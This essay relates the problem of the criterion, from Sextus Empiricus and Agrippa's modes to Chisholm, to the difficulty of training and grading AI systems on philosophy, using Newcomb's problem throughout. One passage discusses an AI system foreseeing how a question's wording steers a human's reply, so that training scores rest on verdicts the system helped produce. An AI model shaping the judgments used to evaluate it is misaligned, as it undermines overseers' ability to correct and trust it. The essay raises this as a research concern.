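# The problem of the criterion and the specification of philosophical competence in AI

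## What it would take to specify good philosophy for a machine

The problem of the criterion concerns how inquiry can begin. A person seems to need a test to sort true beliefs from false ones, but also seems to need some beliefs already sorted to show that the test works. Sextus Empiricus described the problem in antiquity, and philosophers since then have nearly always treated it as a question about human knowledge. It now also arises in engineering, because companies train AI systems that will answer philosophical questions, and shaping those answers requires someone or something to rank them.

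Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory (the study of rational choice), shows the difficulty on a small scale. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a person faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99 percent accuracy has already guessed the person's choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor guessed that the person would take only that box; otherwise it is empty.

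Suppose a developer puts this question to a language model twice and gets two different answers. In one, the model recommends taking only the opaque box. People who do so tend to walk away rich, and people who take both tend to walk away with very little. If the predictor is right with probability *p* whichever way the person chooses, one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and two boxes are worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. At 99 percent accuracy that is $990,000 against $11,000. (The predictor need not be uncanny. One box comes out ahead on this sum as soon as *p* exceeds 0.5005.)

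In the other answer, the model recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so no choice made now can change what the opaque box contains. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* records how defenders of this answer respond to the fact that one-boxers end up rich. They reply that the predictor happens to reward people with an irrational disposition, and that this does not make the disposition rational.

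Both answers are fluent and the arithmetic in both is right. Which should training reward?

Running the experiment would not help, because it would only confirm that one-boxers leave richer, which two-boxers never denied. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Robert Nozick, the philosopher who published the problem in 1969, argued that both lines of reasoning look valid. Asking people does not help much either. Nozick tried the puzzle on many friends and students, and Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes his report that they seemed to "divide almost evenly", with many on each side finding the other side silly. When Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in 1973, his readers' letters favoured one box by 5 to 2.

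Professional philosophers lean the other way, though not by much. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll, 39 percent of 1,071 respondents favoured two boxes, 31 percent favoured one box, and 31 percent gave some other response. Among the 48 respondents who specialise in decision theory, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one. A developer would therefore train a one-boxer by following Gardner's readers but a two-boxer by following the specialists. The developer also cannot treat the specialists' majority as proof. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that one-boxing is the only rational choice, while granting that perhaps most philosophers who have considered the matter think the opposite.

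### Two questions that wait on each other

The developer has run into a pair of questions:

(A) Which pieces of philosophical reasoning are good?

(B) By what criterion can anyone tell?

A criterion here is a general rule or test for telling good philosophical reasoning from bad, or true conclusions from false ones. A verdict is a judgment on one particular argument or answer.

Suppose the developer starts with (A) and marks the one-box answer as the good one. If a colleague asks why, any reason the developer can give, such as that advice is good when the people who follow it do well, is a general rule and therefore an answer to (B).

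The developer could instead start with (B) and adopt dominance, the rule that two-boxers rely on: take the option that does better whatever the state of the world, provided the choice cannot affect that state. This rule settles Newcomb's problem at once. The natural defence of it is that it leads to sensible choices in cases that everybody understands, but that defence appeals to verdicts, which belong to (A). The rival rule, which is to pick the option with the highest average return given that one picks it, leads to the same choices in those cases. The two rules give different answers only where a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect. Decision theorists call these cases Newcomblike, and people's verdicts about them conflict. The uncontested verdicts therefore cannot decide between the rules, and a developer who wants to use the contested ones must first decide which of them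 are correct.

This is one case of a more general problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* gives the general form as two questions: which propositions are true, and how can anyone tell? It also mentions a version confined to ethics, about which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose 1973 lecture brought the problem back into modern discussion, supplied the usual names for two ways to begin answering: particularism, which starts from verdicts and derives the criterion from them, and methodism, which starts from a criterion and uses it to reach verdicts.

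### How a standard gets into a system

A language model first learns to predict text, which presumably includes both good and bad philosophy. Developers then train it further. Whatever standard of good philosophy it ends up with comes largely from this further training, by several routes.

The simplest method is imitation. Someone writes or selects answers worth copying, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that similar answers become more probable. Nobody has to state a standard, because the choice of answers implies one. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, lists this as a clear baseline. (He works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but speaks there only for himself.) He would especially like examples of philosophy "in practice", where an agent has to extend a concept or principle to a case it faces, more than the theoretical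 argument found in most academic papers. Imitation doesn't settle what the model learns. From a hundred examples that recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it may learn the recommendation, the habit of asking what a choice can cause, or just a confident tone.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more probable. The grader may be a person, a written rubric, another model or the same model. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small language model writes eight answers to each prompt, then compares every pair in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. Its judging instructions cover 15 qualities of argument, and it states a preference on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality, but only the overall preference counts as reward. If that preference changes when the order is reversed,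 the pair scores as a tie. This catches judgments that depend on the order of presentation, but it doesn't correct a consistent preference for bad arguments. If the model slightly favored two-boxing in both orders, the procedure would reward that preference.

Written principles are a further route. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models. Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to produce example responses and rankings of responses, which can then train later versions. The principles therefore act on the model partly through examples and scores. Anthropic also deliberately leaves a great deal to judgment. It generally favours cultivated judgment over strict rules, and by good values it does not mean "a fixed set of 'correct' values". A question like Newcomb's therefore still requires a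 verdict on whether a given response fits the text.

Developers also keep some questions out of training and use them to test the result. A held-out test changes nothing inside the model. It works as a filter, since developers keep the versions that score well and drop the others. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built material of this kind: 951 critiques of short argumentative texts, each with human ratings. On one of their measures a model loses marks whenever it ranks two critiques of the same text in a different order from the human rater, and loses more where the human saw a bigger gap. One rater, Emery Cooper, scored 946 of the 951, and her ratings are the ones against which the team ranked several models. Where a model disagrees with her the score counts against the model, and the score alone cannot show which of them was right.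 (Experts who differed widely on a text did discuss it, and could add a revised rating.)

### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

This dependence on graders does little harm in mathematics or programming, because there are independent ways to check an answer. A proof checker will catch bad proofs that a grader passes, and running a program will show that it crashes even if a grader liked its elegance. A sceptic could still ask why anyone trusts the proof checker, so the problem of the criterion remains even here, but it now concerns checks that practitioners don't actively dispute.

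Cooper and colleagues note that recent models have advanced quickly on tasks with checkable results. They contrast these tasks with what they call conceptual questions, such as whether humans have free will. People can make progress on such questions by weighing arguments, but nobody has realistic access to a true answer, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving them. Many topics involve both kinds of problem. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of conditions on voting systems is consistent, but not which conditions a voting system ought to meet.

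Newcomb's problem is also only partly gradable. A grader can mark a model down for miscalculating the $11,000 or for supposing that the predictor acts after the choice. Both of the developer's answers pass those checks, but there is no answer key for whether the average return or the guaranteed extra $1,000 makes a choice rational.

The developer might instead reward good arguments, whatever their conclusions. Cooper and colleagues think that arguments in philosophy are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and they are probably right, since opponents in a debate often agree on which objections matter. Rewarding arguments is a real improvement, but it does not get the developer out of the circle. A two-boxer will think it decisive that the choice cannot change the contents of the box, while a one-boxer will call this true but irrelevant. They grade the same point differently because they answer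 (B) differently. Giving both answers full marks would not solve the problem, since it would teach the model that the matter is a draw, which hardly anyone in the dispute believes.

Other subjects lack an answer key only temporarily. Nobody today can check a forecast about 2040, but Carlsmith observes that people can grade forecasters on shorter-run or older questions and learn something about whom to trust. He thinks philosophy, especially ethics, offers no such substitute. Philosophical opinion shifts and sometimes converges, but convergence doesn't establish that the consensus is correct.

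### Competence, disposition and metaphilosophy

Philosophical competence is the ability and disposition to reason well about questions that have no agreed method for answering them. Some participants in online debate about AI risk divide it into a weak and a strong form. Weak competence covers complex questions whose answers are empirical but can't yet be tested, and where a clear framework improves predictions. One example is whether a proposed AI design would do something that well-informed people would come to regard as terrible. Strong competence covers all philosophical questions, including those of metaethics (what moral claims are, and whether any are true), which appear to have no empirical basis.

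The distinction between weak and strong competence matters for training. Experimenters can select for weak competence by building toy problems whose answers they know, hiding the answers, and keeping the training methods that produce good reasoners. They have no such method for strong competence. It may develop from weak competence unaided, since careful reasoning about hard empirical matters has much in common with careful reasoning about anything, but the person who drew the distinction did not want to rely on this.

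A system may also be able to do good philosophy without being disposed to do it. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy more or less by default, though perhaps later than people would like. He regards getting them to actually do it as the main challenge. The model with two answers to Newcomb's problem, for example, can already argue decently for both, but its essays may be a poor guide to how it would choose if another system were trying to predict its moves in a negotiation.

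Saying what the definition means by reasoning "well" in philosophy requires a metaphilosophy, a view of what philosophy is and what makes it good. Philosophers do not share one. In the PhilPapers survey, 49 percent of respondents to the question on method favoured intuition-based philosophy as useful or important, and 29 percent leaned against it. For experimental philosophy, the figures were 33 percent for and 36 percent against. Asked about the most important aim of philosophy, with several answers allowed, 56 percent chose understanding and 42 percent chose truth or knowledge. Such differences can affect the reward signal. For example, a grader who trusts intuitions about cases may give real weight to the feeling that it is absurd to leave $1,000 on the table, while a grader who distrusts them will want to see a theory.

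Carlsmith doubts that a single correct metaphilosophy must exist. He uses the term "human-like" philosophy, meaning the sort that humans would endorse on reflection, because he thinks some philosophy, especially ethics, may depend on contingent facts about people. If so, teaching it would be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics. He accepts that, as a result, different humans might endorse different ways of doing philosophy, and a developer would then have to ask whose version to build.

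### Mistakes that are hard to reverse

This is urgent because philosophical errors can affect what AI systems do. Carlsmith worries about decisions that AI systems make, or heavily influence, in settings that humans cannot easily follow, where a wrong answer may become effectively "locked in". His examples include early choices about settling space and about global governance. Another is decision theory, since systems that approach it in the wrong way could do catastrophic harm in conflicts and negotiations. He does not think that humanity must solve philosophy before it builds advanced AI. He points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, often with little damage, and that nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill everyone.

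He treats manipulation as the most pressing case. People have only a rough idea of where legitimate persuasion ends, and advanced systems will have to apply that idea in situations that no human has faced. Asking a human does not always solve the problem, because a system may be able to foresee that one wording of the question will bring one reply and a different wording the opposite. It then has to take a view on what counts as manipulation before it can ask. A developer who used those replies as training scores would be relying on verdicts that the system had helped to produce.

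## The ancient argument: Sextus Empiricus and the modes of Agrippa

A developer who scores an AI system against answers that the system helped to produce is reasoning in a circle. Greek philosophers argued about circles of this kind for more than four centuries, mostly in disputes over the criterion of truth, for which each school had its own candidate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), Epicurus relied on sense-impressions, feelings and preconceptions, which he thought people had to accept without proof. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, held that some impressions, the "kataleptic" ones, grasp their object in a way that rules out error. A wise person would assent only to these and so would never be wrong.

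Arcesilaus, who became head of Plato's Academy around 272 BCE and turned it towards scepticism, attacked the guarantee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* sets out his argument. For any accurate impression of an object, one can imagine a second impression that the perceiver could not tell apart from it, but which comes from a different object or from nothing at all. Twins, eggs and wax imprints of the same ring illustrate the first possibility, and dreams and madness the second. This is compatible with most impressions being accurate, but Arcesilaus denied that an accurate impression carries a mark by which the perceiver can recognise it as accurate.

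Carneades, a later head of the Academy, extended the attack to every criterion then on offer. For practical life, he proposed relying on convincing impressions, checking them against other impressions and examining them more closely where much is at stake. He apparently thought that convincing impressions are mostly accurate. This is a claim about how often impressions match their objects, and a Stoic could fairly ask what criterion he had used to establish it.

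### The wheel

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written in the second or third century CE, Sextus Empiricus distinguishes two senses of "criterion". The first is a standard of action, which sceptics have because they follow appearances, hunger and thirst, local custom and the skills of their trades. The second is a standard for believing that something is real or unreal, which he attacks in book 2.

1. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a criterion of truth. The Stoics say that there is one, while Xeniades of Corinth and Xenophanes say that there is not.
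2. Either someone can settle this disagreement or nobody can. If nobody can, nobody is entitled to assert that there is a criterion.
3. To settle it, the parties need an agreed criterion by which to judge.
4. They will not have an agreed criterion until they have settled the disagreement, so they are going in a circle.
5. If one party simply adopts a criterion, that is an assumption, and Sextus refuses to grant it. If the party tests the criterion by a second one, the second needs a third, and so on without end.

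Offering a proof does not help, because the proof needs a criterion to show that it is sound, and the criterion needs a sound proof. Later writers called this argument the wheel, or the *diallelus* (roughly, "through one another"). In a parallel passage, Sextus Empiricus asks whether anyone has approved the criterion. If nobody has, there is no reason to trust it; if somebody has, the same question arises about whatever approved it.

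Step 3 is the most doubtful. An agreed criterion may be necessary to end a dispute, but a person can be right, and have good reason to think so, while others still disagree. Someone who has just walked past an open shop knows that it is open, even if a friend denies it and the two share no theory of perception.

Sextus has a reply of sorts. He thinks the mind can't check its impressions against the things outside it, just as someone who has never met Socrates and has seen only a picture of him can't say whether the picture is a good likeness. This is hard to believe about shops, but much easier to believe about questions without an answer key, where a grader sees only arguments and how they strike people, and never has the correct answer to compare them with.

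### The five modes

The wheel draws on the five "modes", or ways of bringing about suspension of judgment, that Sextus had already described in book 1. He credits them to "the later Sceptics". Another ancient source names Agrippa as their inventor, who probably lived at the end of the first century BCE.

In the mode of dispute, the skeptic cites a disagreement, among ordinary people or philosophers, that nobody has been able to settle. In the mode of relativity, the skeptic points out that a thing appears a certain way to a certain judge in certain circumstances, which leaves open what it is like in itself. Both modes apply to Newcomb's problem, since specialists disagree about it and how strong an argument looks depends on whether the judge trusts intuitions about cases.

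The other three modes deal with attempts to remove the doubt. In the mode of infinite regress, every proof needs a further proof. In the mode of circularity, the proof depends on what it was meant to prove. In the mode of hypothesis, the arguer stops offering proofs and takes something for granted.

Sextus Empiricus gives three objections to stopping at an assumption:

- An opponent who assumes the opposite is equally credible.
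- If the assumption is true, assuming it instead of proving it makes it suspect, and if it is false "the foundation of his argument will be rotten".
- If assuming things is a way of proving them, the arguer might as well assume the conclusion and save the trouble.

The first argument is the serious one. A developer who assumes dominance has no argument to offer a developer who assumes that the best choice is the one with the highest average return. The second shows only that assumptions are risky. The third is clever but overlooks the difference between assuming a conclusion and assuming something more general, which people can test by its many other consequences. A developer who assumes dominance may find that it gives an absurd result in another case and drop it, whereas hard-coding "take both boxes" teaches the developer nothing.

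### Why there are only three endings

In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert restated the last three modes as the Münchhausen trilemma, named after the baron in the tall stories who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He argued that anyone who demands a sufficient justification for every belief must give reasons forever, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere. He advised giving up the demand and keeping every belief open to criticism.

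A diagram can prove that these are the only possibilities. Each claim that somebody makes is a dot, with an arrow to every claim the person offers in its support. Suppose we start at any claim and keep following arrows. If a claim has no arrow out of it, the path stops there, at a claim without support. If it has one, the arrow leads either to a claim already on the path, which makes a circle, or to a new claim. A path that never stops and never repeats must therefore pass through new claims forever.

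With a finite number of claims, the endless path is impossible too. A path through *n* claims runs out of new ones after at most *n* − 1 steps, so its next step must repeat a claim if there is a next step at all. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, makes the general point in a comment on a 2021 essay by Gordon Seidoh Worley: no mathematical structure lacks circles, infinite chains and unjustified starting points all at once. (Strictly speaking, the empty graph does. Someone who makes no claims escapes, and on some readings that describes Sextus.)

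Here is an example with five claims about a grader, each resting on the one below it:

(1) The two-box essay deserved the 8 out of 10 that the grader gave it.

(2) The grader can tell good arguments from bad ones.

(3) The philosophers whose ratings the grader learned from can tell good arguments from bad ones.

(4) The test by which the developer chose those philosophers picks people with that ability.

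(5) The test's model answers are good arguments.

If the developer has no reason to support (5), the path stops there and everything above rests on an assumption. The developer might instead defend (5) by pointing out that the grader gives the model answers high marks. That is a good reason only if (2) is true, so the path runs from (2) down to (5) and back to (2). Or the developer might cite the good judgment of the committee that wrote the model answers, then that of the people who appointed the committee, and so on for as long as anyone keeps asking.

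Real claims usually have several supports, and the paths from a claim through its supports can end in different ways. If the developer has also tested the grader on essays with deliberate arithmetic errors, a second path leads from (2) to something anyone can check. This path is useful, but it supports only the part of (2) about arithmetic.

### The views that accept each ending

Aristotle considered much the same three options and chose to stop at axioms. That makes him a foundationalist, someone who holds that some claims are justified without support from further claims. The graph shows only that the last claim on a path has no other *claim* beneath it, and a foundationalist can reply that experience supports it, or that anyone who understands it can see that it is true. The last claim may be a verdict on a particular case, as particularists hold, or a criterion, as methodists hold. The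 difficulty in philosophy is that people with opposite starting points both report seeing that theirs is true.

Coherentism accepts that paths of support return to where they began. Coherentists usually add that beliefs support each other as parts of a whole rather than along single paths, though whether circular support can be good support is disputed. Montaigne revived the wheel argument in the late sixteenth century after long neglect, and Hegel took it up again in 1807. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hegel's reply as arguably one of the first coherentist replies.

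Infinitism, the view that accepts the infinite regress, had hardly any defenders until the American philosopher Peter Klein took it up in the late 1990s. Klein argued that if arbitrary starting points and circles are both unacceptable, only an unending series of new reasons remains. On his view, nobody has to recite them all, as long as a further reason is available whenever there is cause to ask for one.

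Whether an endless series is a problem depends on what it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two examples. Every natural number has a successor, and few people mind that there are infinitely many numbers. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, there must be infinitely many past events, and physics gives some reason to doubt that. With reasons, the worry is that a finite mind may not have enough different ones.

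Another worry is that endless series of reasons are too easy to construct. For example, one could argue that an essay has at least one merit because it has at least two, that it has at least two because it has at least three, and so on. Every step is valid and no claim appears twice, but the same pattern would equally support the claim that the essay has at least one fault. An infinitist therefore needs a test for which series justify a claim, and that test looks a lot like a criterion.

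Infinitism does better when support is a matter of degree. Suppose there is an endless line of graders, each approved by the next, and any grader is sound with probability 0.9 if the one that approved it is sound, and with probability 0.2 if it is not. If the probability *x* of being sound is the same all along the line, then *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 2/3 without any first grader. Distant graders also hardly matter. If each grader affects those before it only through its immediate neighbour, the soundness of the one ten places along changes the probability for the first by 0.7 to the tenth power, which is less than 3 percentage points. Jeanne Peijnenburg and David Atkinson, who developed this approach, call the effect "fading foundations". But the calculation needs values for the two conditional probabilities, and a developer without an answer key cannot measure them.

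### Whose premises they are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions many readers' view that Sextus condemns regresses, circles and assumptions as bad arguments. A sceptic of his kind, who holds no philosophical doctrines, could hardly hold that circular arguments are bad. Bad arguments also don't normally make people suspend judgment. If someone predicts that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus said so, listeners go on disbelieving it. Sextus may instead have been holding his opponents to their own standards. Machuca, in *The Pyrrhonian Argument*, likewise denies that the sceptic is committed to the principles of justification behind the three modes. Sienkiewicz (2013), in *Five Modes of Scepticism*, argues that combining the modes into a single net requires theoretical assumptions that a sceptic cannot make.

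The graph proves that there are three endings, but concluding that all three are bad takes further premises: that every claim needs support from another claim, that circular support is worthless, and that endless support is too. These premises are also claims in the graph, so a critic can ask what supports them. This is of limited help to the developer, because each premise is plausible on its own. Demski concludes that the three intuitions are naive and that people should revise them, which seems right, though it leaves open which one to give up.

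### A map of ways to ground a machine's standards

The three endings can be used to sort the ways in which a developer might ground an AI system's standards of reasoning.

Justifying answers by fixed written principles ends in an assumption. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is only a partial example because it leaves so much to judgment. Sextus's objection to assumptions applies here, since another company can write down the opposite principles with equal justification. But outsiders can at least read the assumption and criticize it. Each verdict on whether an answer fits the text also needs its own justification.

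An endless series of models, each grading the one before, would match infinitism, but nobody can build one. Any actual arrangement has a finite number of models, so it either stops at one that no other model grades or returns to one already in use. A developer can instead adopt a policy that no grader is exempt from review. The latest reviewer still has to be trusted for the time being, and if the models learned from similar data, each added reviewer may share the mistakes of the last.

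A model that checks its own standards is the circular case. Like the small model that ranked its own answers in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, it can catch inconsistencies but not a mistake that it makes every time. Demski mentions a different danger, that a system able to rewrite itself might discard whatever it could not justify, whereas people mostly keep standards they cannot justify. He thinks such a system can largely avoid this by accepting that it is probably reliable, without requiring proof.

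Actual training mixes these strategies. When a model scores answers against a written text, one line of justification for the score ends at the text. Another rests on the model's skill at reading such texts, which comes from earlier training and perhaps from the scores of earlier models. It therefore makes more sense to classify each line of justification separately than to classify a whole company.

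Here, "grounding" can also mean either causing or justifying. Training data cause a model to have certain standards, and this causal explanation can be complete even if nobody can defend the standards. The trilemma concerns only their justification.

The map also does not rank the strategies. One document might require a model to look for the weakest premise in its own argument, and another might require it to agree with whoever spoke last. Both end in an assumption, so they are in the same place on the map, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

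## Chisholm's three answers of 1973 and their machine versions

Even if every line of justification ends in an assumption, a person still has to choose which assumption to start from. Chisholm's 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*, is largely about that choice.

Chisholm borrows an image from Descartes, in which someone wants to throw the bad apples out of a pile before they infect the rest. This is easy, because everyone knows how a good apple looks, feels and tastes. Bad beliefs can infect good ones too, but nobody starts with an agreed way of telling them apart. Science and common sense seem to be good methods of sorting beliefs, and the natural evidence for this is that they produce good beliefs. A sceptic will then ask why anyone who can already recognise good beliefs needs a method.

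Chisholm asks the developer's questions (A) and (B) about knowledge. (A) becomes "What do we know?" and (B) becomes "By what criteria can we decide whether we know it?" A sceptic thinks neither can be answered, because answering either one requires answering the other first. A methodist answers (B) first. Chisholm's example is John Locke, who held that a belief is credible only if it stands in the right relation to the believer's sensations. David Hume adopted the same test and recommended burning books that failed it. A particularist answers (A) first, as Thomas Reid did in the eighteenth century and G. E. Moore in the twentieth. Chisholm imagines Moore raising a hand and saying that if a theory implies that nobody can know it is a hand, this counts against the theory.

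### Two objections to starting with a rule

Chisholm objects that every methodist's starting rule is arbitrary. It covers an enormous range of cases, and methodists give no reason for choosing it over another. He finds this especially odd in empiricists, who want to proceed cautiously from experience but begin with a sweeping generalisation.

Basic probability theory supports Chisholm. If a rule implies a verdict on each of 20 cases, the rule can't be more probable than the least probable of those verdicts. Assuming the rule is therefore at least as risky as assuming any one verdict. But particularists start from many verdicts. With 20 independent ones, each with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. So particularists are safer only if they can give up a few verdicts without giving up the theory.

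His other objection is to empiricism in particular, which he thinks rejects real knowledge along with false beliefs. By Hume's test, people can know their present sensations and almost nothing else, not even that there are trees, houses or other people. Chisholm takes this result as a sign that the test is wrong. He borrows Reid's comparison with a traveller who may follow the wrong road without suspicion while the going is good, but can hardly miss the mistake when the road ends in a coal pit.

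A stubborn empiricist could accept that we know nothing about trees and call this a surprising discovery rather than a sign of error. Hauptli (2009), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on Chisholm's "The Problem of the Criterion"*, notes that Chisholm presumes particularism when he argues with methodists, and that this weakens his criticism. This is true of the coal-pit objection, since "we know about trees" is a judgment about a particular case. The charge of arbitrariness doesn't depend on any such judgment, but it also applies to particularists, because they too start from something they haven't given a reason for.

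### Why Chisholm remained a particularist

Chisholm's own practice shows how a particularist gets from verdicts to criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* gives an example from his 1966 textbook. He proposed, roughly, that if people believe they are perceiving something with a certain sensible quality, it is evident to them that something has that quality. Now take a man who knows that he has swallowed a hallucinogenic drug and who believes he is perceiving a unicorn. The principle seems to make it evident to him that there is a unicorn. Chisholm therefore meant to exclude beliefs that occur in some wider situation that overrides them. This gets rid of the unicorn, but somebody now has to judge which situations override. (He revised his definitions so often that a joke dictionary of philosophy turned his name into a verb for it.)

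Chisholm didn't claim to have refuted anyone. He wrote that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". The particularist assumes some verdicts and the methodist assumes a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the sceptic assumes both that neither question has an answer independent of the other and that questions without independent answers have no answers. Chisholm concluded that scepticism has no more to recommend it than its rivals. He added only one point in favour of his own view, that "we do know many things, after all", which he had assumed from the start.

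Chisholm later gave a better reason for particularism in a 1988 reply to the philosopher Robert Amico. He argued that a particularist can work out a reasonable account of knowledge, whereas methodists and sceptics can't make progress in epistemology. This is a decent practical argument, though the particularist's account counts as progress only if the starting verdicts are mostly true. Chisholm still held that the problem has no solution, and he allowed that someone might find a better form of methodism than empiricism.

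### Solving the problem, dissolving it, counting the answers

Amico had complained that Chisholm gave no independent reason to reject methodism or scepticism. He proposed to dissolve the problem instead. For Amico, a question is a problem for someone when it leaves them in rational doubt, so that withholding belief is the justified attitude. Answering the question removes the doubt and solves the problem, while showing that no adequate answer is possible removes the doubt and dissolves the problem. People stop wondering how to make a square circle once they see that it's impossible, and Amico thought they could likewise stop looking for an answer to the problem of the criterion once they see that none could be justified to the sceptic.

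Sharon Ryan objected in 1996 that this accepts that the sceptic is right. Amico replied that sceptics can't justify their position to particularists or methodists either, so scepticism isn't a solution. This doesn't seem to help him much, because the sceptic claimed that the questions can't be answered, and Amico agrees. Andrew Cling objects that the problem doesn't need a sceptic. People who reject scepticism hold several commitments that are individually plausible but can't all be true, and they would still hold them if there were no sceptics.

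The square circle is also a poor comparison for a developer, because nobody has to build one, but a developer who dissolves the problem of the criterion still has to mark two essays on Newcomb's problem.

Philosophers don't agree on how many answers there are, either. Cling (1994) argued in *Posing the problem of the criterion* for eight that are not sceptical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two more that he did not consider, so there are at least eleven, counting scepticism. Pickavance (2011) defends only two solutions in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, and notes that Thomas Kelly had found a spectrum between particularism and methodism. The count depends largely on how finely one divides the views. On several of the added answers, we revise verdicts and rules together instead of putting either first. Cling defended a view of this kind in 1994 but had given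 it up for a sceptical position by 2009.

### The machine particularist

Chisholm's three answers each correspond to something a developer could do. A machine particularist would collect the verdicts that philosophers find secure and train a model on them. (AI writers in the 2010s discussed related designs as "black-box", and designs that start from an explicit method as "white-box".)

There may not be many such verdicts to collect. In the PhilPapers survey, none of the 40 main questions has an answer that 80 percent of respondents accept or lean towards. Realism about the external world comes closest, at 79.5 percent. On 16 of the 40, no answer reaches half. Many of these questions are about theories, though, and a particularist would rather start from cases. The survey included some famous ones:

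| Case | Leading answer | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Would you enter a machine that simulates a wonderful life? | No, 77% | Yes, 13% |
| Does the rule-follower in Searle's "Chinese room" understand? | No, 67% | Yes, 18% |
| Should one divert a trolley so that it kills one person, not five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Does a person survive replacement of the brain by a digital copy? | No, 54% | Yes, 27% |
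| Does a person survive a teletransporter that uses new matter? | No, 40% | Yes, 35% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes, 39% | One box, 31% |
| Sleeping Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads, twice if tails. On waking, how probable is heads? | One-third, 28% | One-half, 19% |

Even the top rows are less useful to the developer than they seem. If answers to the first four cases were unrelated, only about 18 percent of respondents would side with the majority on all four. The answers are surely related, so the real figure will differ. Familiarity is also a problem, since 714 of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer.

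These figures exaggerate the disagreement in philosophy as a whole, since there is little reason to survey philosophers about verdicts they all share. One such verdict did appear in the survey, as part of a list of which beings are conscious. Of 1,092 respondents, 95 percent accepted that some adult humans are conscious, and only two rejected it. A patient developer could probably find hundreds of equally secure verdicts.

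Somebody would still have to decide which verdicts count as secure. A developer who sets the cut-off at 80 percent agreement among professional philosophers has adopted a criterion before collecting the first verdict. Chisholm could reply that he needs no test to know that he has a hand. That works for a philosopher thinking about his own hand, but a developer has to give the training team a list of verdicts and some way of extending it.

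Suppose the developer gets past this and has 30 yes-or-no cases, 20 agreed and 10 disputed. The developer hopes to learn from the agreed cases how to settle the disputed ones, but there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to settle those ten, and all of them fit the agreed cases. Adding another 2,000 agreed cases wouldn't by itself reduce that number. Settling one disputed case would halve it, but settling three would still leave 128 possibilities.

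Most of the 1,024 patterns are silly, because they treat similar cases differently for no reason. The developer could keep only the patterns that follow from some short, general rule, and perhaps only two would remain, one that follows from dominance and one that follows from choosing the option with the best average return. But these are the two rules that divide people over Newcomb's problem. The preference for short rules is also a criterion, and it didn't come from the 20 verdicts.

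Training would still produce some pattern of answers, which would depend on the model's earlier training data, the wording of the examples, and other things the developer did not choose with Newcomb's problem in mind. The developer could find the pattern by asking the model the ten disputed questions, but would have no agreed way to mark the answers.

It can also be hard to tell which cases are disputed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) labels a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomblike problems "capability" or "attitude", presumably to separate questions that have a right answer from those that depend on one's view. One attitude question, which really is disputed, asks whether to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. (In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both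 defect.) Another describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, then asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. Hardly anyone would say yes, so a developer who trained only on the capability questions would leave out a very secure verdict.

The study scores the similarity of two agents by how often their answers match. A particularist should be careful with this score, because two models that both give the agreed verdict in all 20 undisputed cases and opposite answers in all 10 disputed ones would still match 67 percent of the time.

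### The machine methodist

A machine methodist writes the rubric first and accepts whatever verdicts it yields. The methodist could base a rubric on dominance or on the best average return, and either would sound reasonable to someone who had never heard of Newcomb's problem. Under the average-return rubric, the one-box essay gets full marks and the two-box essay gets none, while the dominance rubric reverses the marks. Whether the methodist trains a one-boxer or a two-boxer therefore depends on which rubric they happen to write.

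Researchers have already written opposing instructions for this case, though for a different purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies adjustments to a model's internal activity meant to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. One of its instructions is to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems, aims at the best long-term outcome and takes one box. The contrasting instruction describes someone who wants immediate, guaranteed rewards, is sceptical of predictors and takes both boxes.

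This may be fine for producing two contrasting behaviours, but the instruction for two-boxing would be a bad rubric for philosophy because it supports the two-boxers' verdict with reasons they reject. Two-boxers can grant that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time and have no special liking for immediate rewards. The instruction omits their actual argument, which is that the choice can't change what is in the box. A model trained this way might learn to distrust forecasts.

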